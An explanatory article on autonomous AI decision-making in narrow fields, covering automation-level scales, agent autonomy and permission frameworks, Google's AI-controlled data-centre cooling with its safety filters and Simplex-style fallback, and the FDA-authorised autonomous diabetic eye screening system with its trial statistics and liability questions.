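# AI systems that decide on their own in narrow fields: from advice to action

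## What separates an adviser from a system that acts

Many AI systems are *advisory systems*, which give information or a recommendation, such as a risk estimate or a suggested treatment, and leave the decision and the action to a person. Other systems make *autonomous decisions*, which they put into effect without a person approving the particular case. They usually do this within one limited field. For example, software adjusts the cooling of a data centre, screens photographs of the eye for disease, or drives a taxi around a city.

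The same software can do either job. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, and for one applicant the estimate is 4 per cent. The bank could use the model in four ways:

- It shows the score to a clerk, who decides.
- It shows the score with a recommendation to lend, and the clerk accepts or rejects it.
- It approves the loan, and the money goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk objects before then.
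- It approves the loan and pays at once. Nobody at the bank looks at the application.

The model uses the same data and gives the same 4 per cent in each arrangement, but what the bank has connected it to determines what happens when the clerk is out for the afternoon. If the model only provides a score or a recommendation, the bank makes no loan while the clerk is away, but if the loan goes ahead unless the clerk objects by a deadline, the money goes out anyway. The arrangement with a deadline therefore already produces autonomous decisions, even though a person is watching, because not objecting to a loan isn't the same as approving it.

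In practice the line is less clean. A clerk with two hundred recommendations to get through before closing may accept them all. *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, and with enough of it an adviser becomes something close to a decider without anyone touching the software. (The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender leans on it heavily.)

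### The steps of a decision

Deciding on a loan involves several jobs. A person or a system has to gather facts about the applicant, analyse them, choose whether to lend, and then send the money or a refusal. Later, someone should check how the loan turned out. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision, to an angry applicant or to the bank's owners.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work up to the point of action in much this way, into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The model is meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Each stage can have a different level of automation. One bank might fully automate the first two stages, with software that collects payslips and credit histories and computes the risk,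 while a clerk makes every lending decision. Another might automate only the last stage, so that a clerk reads the paper file and decides, and software then makes the payment.

*Algorithms in the court*, a study of judges, asks survey respondents how fair they find automation at each of the same stages. In its description of fact-gathering, a computer at low automation gathers the information, displays it and offers to filter it. At full automation, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises the data without displaying any of it. A clerk who then makes the decision can have complete authority over it but only the software's analysis to base it on.

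An older scale treats the task as a whole. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and other fields have long used them. Applied to the loan, in the form that became standard after 2000, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the clerk does it all |
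| 2 | Lists every possible answer |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one answer, which the clerk may ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the clerk approves |
| 6 | Gives the clerk a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the clerk |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the clerk only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the clerk only if the computer so decides |
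| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the clerk |

At level 5 the system acts only if the clerk approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the clerk objects in time. Levels 7 and above differ only in what the clerk learns afterwards. The scale suits choosing and acting better than fact-gathering, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies it only to the decision and action stages.

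In a text hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that single ladders of this kind, including the well-known levels of driving automation, can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. Automation and human control can increase together. For example, a bank can let software make payments on its own while giving its lending manager tighter spending caps and a faster way to stop payments than a manager of clerks had. Sheridan also came to have doubts, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

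The timing of human checks matters a great deal. Under *prior approval*, a person must accept each decision before it takes effect. Under *retrospective review*, a person examines all decisions, or a sample, after they take effect. A bank that pays out loans within seconds and audits one in fifty the following month uses retrospective review, and the applicant may have spent the money before the audit.

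People are responsible for the result in all four arrangements, but which people depends on the arrangement. The clerk is responsible for the choices they make. If nobody looked at a loan, the natural person to hold responsible is whoever set the cut-off score and switched the payments on.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. An AI agent here is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as a computer. The paper compares the levels using the same model, tools and request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

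As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests a search query or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over any of the others at any time. A *consultant* leaves the planning and the work to the agent, but comments, answers questions and can pause it. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance when a database requires a password. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

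The loan fits these roles imperfectly. A clerk who clicks "accept" might be an operator with a helpful tool or an approver at the end of a process in which everything else is already settled, and the click looks the same in both cases. The arrangement with a deadline fits none of the roles exactly, because an approver has to act before the money moves and an observer cannot stop a single case. There is also no separate role for a person who has to live with the decision but has no control over it, which is roughly the applicant's position.

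Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. They define autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and developers can raise or lower it without changing the model or its surroundings. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

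*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of methods for evaluating agents, instead treats autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. On that definition, the bank's model is equally autonomous in all four arrangements, whereas its autonomy varies under the definition of Feng and colleagues. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a product is autonomous even if they agree about what it does.

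There is some evidence that the autonomy AI systems exercise in use does not simply follow their capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 (at the 99.9th percentile) between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have jumped at each release if autonomy simply followed capability. Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of users was growing fast and they may have been attempting more ambitious work. Later in the year there was a clearer example, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes. The company changed a default setting,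 which moved many users from approving each action to an automated check.

The separation is harder to maintain when measuring an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals, then with consultation and so on, until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. But this test can't distinguish an agent that needs help because it is weak from one whose developer built it to stop and ask. They also concede that neighbouring levels can differ less than they appear to. If an agent can earn money for itself after one easy click of approval, it poses much the same risk as an agent that needs no click.

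### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a procedure for a company, in this case ExxonMobil. It starts from how firms treat people. An engineer may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature. *Permission* is what a system is allowed to do, as distinct from what it is able to do.

Reviewers start by grading what the system can do, from C1 (it returns a result when called) to C5 (it can run a whole operation on its own). Then they ask what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and they set an allowed level from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls the system for one task at a time. At A2, it recommends. At A3, it acts under supervision. At A4, people set the goal and the constraints but don't watch the steps, and at A5, they set only policy. If the risk is unacceptable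 even at A1, the application goes back for redesign.

Two of ExxonMobil's systems operate one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can do the whole job, from spotting a gap to launching the repair (C4), but a person approves the consequential steps (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and complete analytical tasks (C3), but it only advises (A2) because engineers can't take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. These are the company's judgements about its own software, and Zheng and colleagues leave for later how much such judgements vary between applications.

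The scheme's limits on permission look wrong for narrow systems. Each capability level has a ceiling, and a C1 system may go no higher than A1. The bank's scoring model is clearly a C1 system, yet nothing stops the bank from connecting it to the payment system and letting it lend unattended. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, and Feng and colleagues make the same point about simple tasks. A system that can't plan can still act alone if someone has narrowed the job enough that it requires no planning.

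The scheme does capture well how failures change as permission rises. At A2 a failure is bad advice, which a person may still catch. At A3 it is an unwanted action. At A4, with nobody supervising the steps, failures tend to come from the design. For the bank, that would mean a badly chosen cut-off applied to thousands of loans before anyone noticed.

Permission to act also has to specify where and when it applies. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, ties each authorisation to one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same machine might work alone in a warehouse but under supervision in a care home. The company has an interest in the proposal because it relies on the company's own standards. A robot would start with provisional authorisation and earn fuller authorisation through logged, supervised work. For one kind of care-home task,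 *ARC* suggests a threshold of 400 hours with very few interventions, but Eide and Holt have not validated this figure.

The bank's written rules might let the software pay out a loan alone if the amount is under 10,000 euros, the applicant has been a customer for two years, and the income figure comes directly from a payroll record. These are its *operating limits*, the written conditions (tasks, people, places, inputs, sizes of action) within which a system may act alone. An application for 12,000 euros goes to a clerk, as does one where the estimate is very uncertain. This is *escalation*, handing a case to a person because it lies outside the operating limits or is too uncertain. A *hard stop* is a fixed rule that blocks an action whatever the AI model concludes, such as a ban on sending money to any account on the fraud list. If the payroll feed breaks at night, the bank needs a *fallback*,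 the safe state or simpler controller that takes over when the system cannot continue. Here, the fallback could be to hold every application until morning.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

The scoring model is narrow because it can't do anything else. If it receives a customer's letter of complaint, it will return an error or a meaningless number. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, so only permissions and technical restrictions keep it to one field. The bank could put one on the loan desk and tell it to handle only applications. Applicants might not notice the difference, but this model could also make sense of a letter explaining six months without pay, which is a good reason to want it there. With the wrong access, it could also change somebody's overdraft.

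Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to consider this difference when they chose 30 products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They wanted general-purpose agents, and judged each candidate by what it could do in practice rather than how it was advertised. They included Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for programming, because an agent that can write and run code can use code to do many other things. They left out GitHub Copilot because they considered it a tool for coding only.

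Their entries also show that a product's name is a poor guide to the user's role. In a single ChatGPT window, users can ask questions or have the system act on websites, and they may not anticipate which request will have consequences outside the chat. With Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot for building business agents, a person sets up the agent step by step, and its actions require approval by default. But once deployed, an agent triggered by a change to a record can run in the background without approval. Its field stays narrow because it can reach only certain databases and internal tools, and the business customer largely decides which ones.

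The two kinds of narrowness therefore fail differently. Engineers have to build new functions before a scoring model can do anything but score, whereas a general-purpose model can go beyond its role if someone changes a permission or a restriction fails. Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot should recognise that medication is outside its permission, decline, and call a nurse. If that limit exists only in the model's instructions, it works only when the model recognises that the request is for medication, while a locked medicine cupboard keeps the robot from the insulin even when the model doesn't.

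## Google's data-centre cooling, from recommendations to direct control

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove before it damages the servers. Operators control this equipment by choosing *setpoints*, target values such as the temperature of the chilled water, and simpler controllers adjust the machines to meet them. Good setpoints are hard to choose because the machines affect one another. For instance, running the cooling towers harder uses more electricity but can save even more in the chillers. The best combination also changes with the weather and the servers' workload.

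In 2016 Google had software that suggested settings to its operators. By 2018 the software was changing the settings directly.

### The recommender

Google built the first system with DeepMind, its AI laboratory. As Evans and Gao explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), the engineers trained a set of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's future *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The engineers trained two more sets of networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that they could simulate each recommended action beforehand and check that it would not push the data centre past its operating limits. The operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand.

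In a live test, PUE dropped sharply when the team switched the recommendations on and jumped back up when they switched them off. Evans and Gao reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, or a 15 per cent cut in total overhead after accounting for electrical losses and other inefficiencies. The saving in total electricity use is much smaller than 40 per cent. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15 per cent lowers the PUE to about 1.10 and saves a little under 2 per cent of the building's electricity, which is still a lot for a company of Google's size. But the published graph covers a single "typical day", and Evans and Gao write in one place that the saving was "up to" 40 per cent and in another that the system achieved 40 per cent consistently.

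### Direct control every five minutes

The data-centre operators wanted more automation. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), they had learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer, but following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

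The system that Google built in response runs in a loop:

1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards the actions that would break a safety constraint, along with those it has low confidence in, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
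4. It sends that action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints.
5. If the action passes, the local system carries it out.

The system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and nobody approves them individually. Instead, the operators write the constraints in advance and can end AI control whenever they choose.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which filter actions before they are carried out. The first is uncertainty estimation. The software calculates a confidence level for each of billions of possible actions and eliminates those with low confidence. The second is two-layer verification, which covers steps 3 and 4. The cloud software checks actions against constraints that the operators defined, and the local system then checks them against its own. If the cloud software has a fault, the local system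 can still block its commands.

The other six deal with problems once the system is running. Google monitors continuously for broken constraints, and if the AI system breaks one, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The handover is gradual to protect the equipment from a sudden change. The cloud and the building communicate constantly, presumably so that a lost connection is noticed quickly. The conventional on-site rules remain in place as a fallback, and a human command overrides any AI action.

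Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the energy savings. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### What the savings figures support

Cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and around 30 per cent better nine months later. These figures measure the energy needed for each unit of cooling, so they are not directly comparable with the 40 per cent cut in total cooling energy in 2016. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples in the same period. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

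These are Google's own figures for its plant, and there was no independent trial. *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018), in the trade publication Electronics Cooling, remarked that much of the data remained unpublished. Because the comparison is with past performance, other changes, such as new equipment, could also have contributed to the savings. The graph shows performance over the trailing twelve months, so part of the climb could come from months before the launch dropping out of the average. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how many times it failed over or an operator stepped in. Those counts would be more useful than the savings for judging the system's safety.

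Google seems not to have published results for the system since. It reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, but that figure reflects everything from building design to the choice of servers, so it doesn't measure what AI control contributes.

### A stricter test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use.

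For three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI system used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant. But the tests ran between seasons, and the advantage was smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when machines running near full capacity leave fewer choices.

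The paper also describes constraint checking in much more detail than Google's posts do. The system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Software can check an action with certainty before sending it, but it has to predict the resulting sensor readings. At each step the system sampled 100,000 actions that met all 59 action constraints, predicted the consequences of each, and added a margin for uncertainty. If the networks predicted 24°C and the margin was 1°C, the system treated the action as leading to 25°C. It discarded every action that broke a limit once the margin was added, and from the rest it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that control went back to the rule-based controller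 when no action was safe.

This filter depends on the accuracy of the predictions, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They found that their networks often predicted from the current state of the plant without using the proposed action. The old controller had made the same choices so consistently that the historical data contained little about the effects of other choices. The networks still scored well on that data, so ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one setpoint at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

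Writing the constraints down was also hard. Facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but had never needed to list every possible problem in mathematical form. Some sets of constraints left no permissible action, and others were so tight that the rule-based controller also broke them.

Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because it could be *predictive control*, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, another Google team, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, used predictive control on the fans and water valves of a server floor. To keep exploration safe, they held each fan and valve within a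 set range and limited how much it could change in each 30-second step. They estimated that the system could save about 9 per cent of server-floor cooling costs.

### Deployment since then

Several companies have since given AI systems direct control of cooling. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which the software sets the airflow in one data-centre region. Engineers trained it in a physics-based simulator to avoid the risks of learning on live equipment. The fans used 20 per cent less energy on average and the site used 4 per cent less water. By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

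*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with cooling-control software at a commercial data centre in China. The operator at first let the software control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. After that worked, it allowed 6 and then all 11. Over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, cooling energy relative to the servers' energy fell by 14 to 21 per cent, and the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limit.

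Amazon's software was still advisory when it covered more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software calculated settings every hour, which building operators then reviewed and typed in. Operators did not yet trust a new and complicated algorithm. Direct control also raised a security concern, because the access needed to change these settings would have let the software change others that could disable a unit completely.

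Adoption was still uneven in 2026. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google posts, now heads Phaidra, which announced AI-driven control of liquid cooling on Nvidia systems in production (Phaidra, 2026). NTT Data and Daikin were about to begin a trial, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. For example, Meta's 20 per cent saving covers only fans, whereas the figures from Luo and colleagues cover a whole chiller plant.

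### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Google's combination of monitoring and fallback resembles *runtime assurance*, an older design from control engineering in which a controller's commands are checked while it operates and unsafe ones are replaced. One well-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

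The complex controller can even be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft dived from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

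It had to act well before the aircraft reached the ground. Similarly, the monitor in a Simplex design has to check more than whether the system is within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if the system can also stay within its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore lets the complex controller take its next action only if the simple controller could still keep the system within its limits afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

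Suppose the air in front of a row of servers must not exceed 27°C. The AI system proposes to slow the fans, which could warm the air by at most 1°C before the next check in five minutes. If the simple controller then has to turn the cooling up to full, the air could warm by at most another 2°C before it starts to cool. The monitor allows the proposal only if

current temperature + 1 + 2 ≤ 27.

At 23.5°C the total is 26.5°C, so the fans slow down. Five minutes later the air has reached 24.5°C, and the total for the same proposal is 27.5°C. The monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over, and the air peaks at 26.5°C at worst. A monitor that checked only whether the next step would exceed 27°C would have let the AI system continue to 25.5°C and then 26.5°C. From there, the air could reach 28.5°C before the cooling took effect.

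Because this rule doesn't depend on how the AI system works, engineers can retrain the neural networks without having to verify the monitor and the simple controller again. This is useful when the networks change every day, as they did for Luo and colleagues. The guarantee relies on the 1°C and 2°C figures being right, so it fails if a blocked filter raises the real figure to 4°C.

In the traditional design, the simple backup controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after its mistake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network.

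As Gamble and Gao describe it, Google's system fails over automatically if the AI violates a safety constraint, whereas a Simplex monitor switches while recovery is still certain. Failing over after a violation is fine if the constraints are set well short of the temperatures that harm servers. They may well be, but Gamble and Gao give neither the margin nor a proof that the old rules can always restore safe conditions.

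### Why cooling suits this design

According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the main difficulty in a Simplex design is the switching logic, which requires a clear line between safe and unsafe states. In a data centre, sensors can measure much of what separates the two. Meta, for example, keeps most of its data centres between 18 and 30°C and between 13 and 80 per cent relative humidity. The air also warms slowly enough for a check every few minutes to be useful, and there is usually already a conventional controller that can take over. Even so, Luo and colleagues needed 83 constraints and many conversations with facility managers.

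Other fields lack some of these advantages. Stopping is an obvious fallback for a car, but a stopped car can be a hazard. For the bank in the earlier example, no sensor shows that a loan is unfair or that the applicant will default. The bank can still block any automatic loan above 10,000 euros, because software can check the amount before the money moves. But no simple controller can take over after a bad loan and bring the money back.

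## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to report on diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It was the first authorisation of this kind in any field of medicine. If the software wrongly clears a diseased eye, there may be no sign of trouble for months. The maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is now called LumineticsCore.

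Diabetic eye screening looks for *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes should have regular eye exams. Fewer than half of those in the United States keep to the schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The exam usually means a separate trip to a specialist. One patient told KFF Health News about taking the bus there, having drops to widen the pupils, and waiting a week for the results.

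### From photograph to result

Suppose a woman of 50 with diabetes visits her family doctor. An assistant, who may never have photographed an eye before a four-hour course, takes two pictures of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

Within seconds, an algorithm checks whether the four pictures are usable. If they aren't, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the assistant tries again. After three failures, the assistant puts in drops to widen the pupils and can try up to three more times.

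Once the pictures pass, a second algorithm checks for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Separate detectors find each type of damage, and another machine-learning step combines their outputs. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the woman then gets one of two results. Either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and she should see an eye specialist, or it hasn't and she should come back for screening in 12 months.

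The software is autonomous only in that nobody has to look at the photographs. It doesn't book appointments or treat the eye, and unlike software in a Utah pilot, it can't renew prescriptions. The FDA expects a physician to review the result and advise the patient.

This matters most when the result is negative. A specialist examines the patients who follow up on a referral, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary trip and some worry. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go untreated for a year. In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the FDA reasons that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings offer further chances to catch it. Patients should still see an eye specialist about conditions the software doesn't look for, such as glaucoma.

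The FDA authorised the system only for adults of 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. If the software can't produce a result even after the drops, the clinic has to refer the patient, because a cataract or serious retinopathy may be spoiling the pictures. IDx can't retrain the software whenever it likes, whereas Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling networks daily. A protocol sets out which changes are large enough to require a new submission to the FDA.

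### The trial behind the authorisation

Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy in the first half of 2017. The practices' own staff ran the AI exam. A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and made scans that show swelling. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's results. Abràmoff and colleagues treated these grades as correct, so they compared the software with experts who had better pictures.

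IDx paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. To keep the company from influencing the outcome, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

The two main measures were *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the software clears. The researchers had set thresholds of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity in advance. The software flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. After a statistical adjustment that made little difference, its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity was 90.7 per cent. It produced a result for 96.1 per cent of the people whose images the reading centre could grade. About a quarter of participants needed pupil-dilating drops.

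The margin on sensitivity is thin. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below 85. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. Still, the software did best on the most serious cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight according to the photographs alone, and 47 of 51 when the swelling scans were also counted.

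Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent against the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so they don't establish that the software is better than an ophthalmologist, but they make its miss rate of 13 per cent look less alarming.

### What a result means in different populations

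If the software flags the woman, her chance of having the disease depends not only on sensitivity and specificity but also on the *prevalence*, the share of the people screened who have it. In the trial the prevalence was 24 per cent, partly because the researchers had sought out extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. Among the other participants it was 19 per cent.

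Suppose that 1,000 people have usable photographs, that 24 per cent of them have the disease, and that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the trial. The software flags 209 of the 240 people with the disease (87.2 per cent) and 71 of the 760 without it (9.3 per cent). So 209 of the 280 people it flags, or 75 per cent, have the disease. At 10 per cent prevalence, that share falls to 51 per cent.

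| Out of 1,000 people | 24% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 209 | 87 |
| Diseased but cleared | 31 | 13 |
| Healthy but flagged | 71 | 84 |
| Healthy and cleared | 689 | 816 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that a cleared person is free of it | 95.7% | 98.5% |

At 10 per cent prevalence, a referral is right about half the time. That may be acceptable where specialists have free appointments. Where people wait months, false alarms delay patients who need treatment, so a clinic might sensibly have a person check the flagged photographs before referring anyone. The system would be unacceptable if a positive result started treatment automatically, because about half of those treated would be false alarms.

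Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. At 24 per cent prevalence, one in 23 people cleared by the system has the disease, compared with one in 65 at 10 per cent. Sending people home without a human reading is therefore safer when prevalence is low, even though a larger share of referrals is then unnecessary. Whether the system is fit to act alone depends on whether the result is positive or negative, and on how common the disease is among the people screened.

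Accuracy can also differ between populations, which the table does not show. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes using the system on 81 people aged 8 to 21, of whom it flagged 25. A retina specialist reviewed all the images, because the FDA had not authorised the system for patients so young. Measured against that review, the system's specificity was only 79 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. One likely reason is that younger people often have a shinier retinal surface, which the software can misidentify as fatty deposits.

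### Liability, payment and the word "autonomous"

A doctor who reads an image is normally responsible for the reading. IDx-DR works without a doctor's reading, so its maker took on the liability. Lecture slides by Abràmoff, hosted by CalTRC (2024), assign liability to the clinician for assistive AI and to the AI's creator for autonomous AI. IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

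The policy of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, is that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints the policy. The argument is that the developer is best placed to know and reduce the risks. That makes sense for a misreading, which the assistant who took the photograph could hardly have spotted, but less sense if the clinic never passes on the result or screens someone outside the system's operating limits.

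How much protection clinicians get is uncertain. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff (2023), expect courts to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, but say that only lawsuits will bring real clarity. Developers may also try to cap their liability by contract. In their analysis, doctors run the clearest risk when they disregard a correct recommendation, which gives them a legal reason to defer to the software even when they have doubts.

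The exam also got its own billing code, 92229, in 2021, because with no doctor reading the images there was no reader's fee to claim. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covers the exam, and private insurers have followed.

The AMA, which maintains these codes, sorts medical software into three classes. Under its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, *assistive* software presents relevant data without drawing a conclusion. *Augmentative* software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but leaves the interpretation to a clinician. *Autonomous* software reaches a clinically meaningful interpretation without a clinician taking part at the time. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, gives code 92229 as its example of an autonomous service.

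The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software acts unless a doctor stops it in time. At Level III, it starts treatment and continues until a doctor intervenes. IDx-DR seems to belong at Level I, since a person has to arrange the referral. That is only about level 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests and a person approves. "Autonomous" here describes how the software reaches its conclusion, so a product with that label may take no action itself.

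### Completed exams and slow uptake

The system's practical advantage is that patients get the exam and its result during a visit they are already making. Wolf and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 164 young people at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. One group had the AI exam on the spot, and the other received a referral to an eye specialist with a scripted explanation of why it mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months.

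Much of the gap comes from the study's design, since one group could be screened at the same visit and the other had to make another appointment. A photograph taken at that visit and read remotely by a person might have led to a similar completion rate. Wolf and colleagues didn't test that option, but they recommend that future studies do.

Of the 25 people whom the software flagged, 16 (64 per cent) saw a specialist within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group. The two groups aren't really comparable, because the 25 had just learned that they might have a disease, whereas the others had been told to get a routine check.

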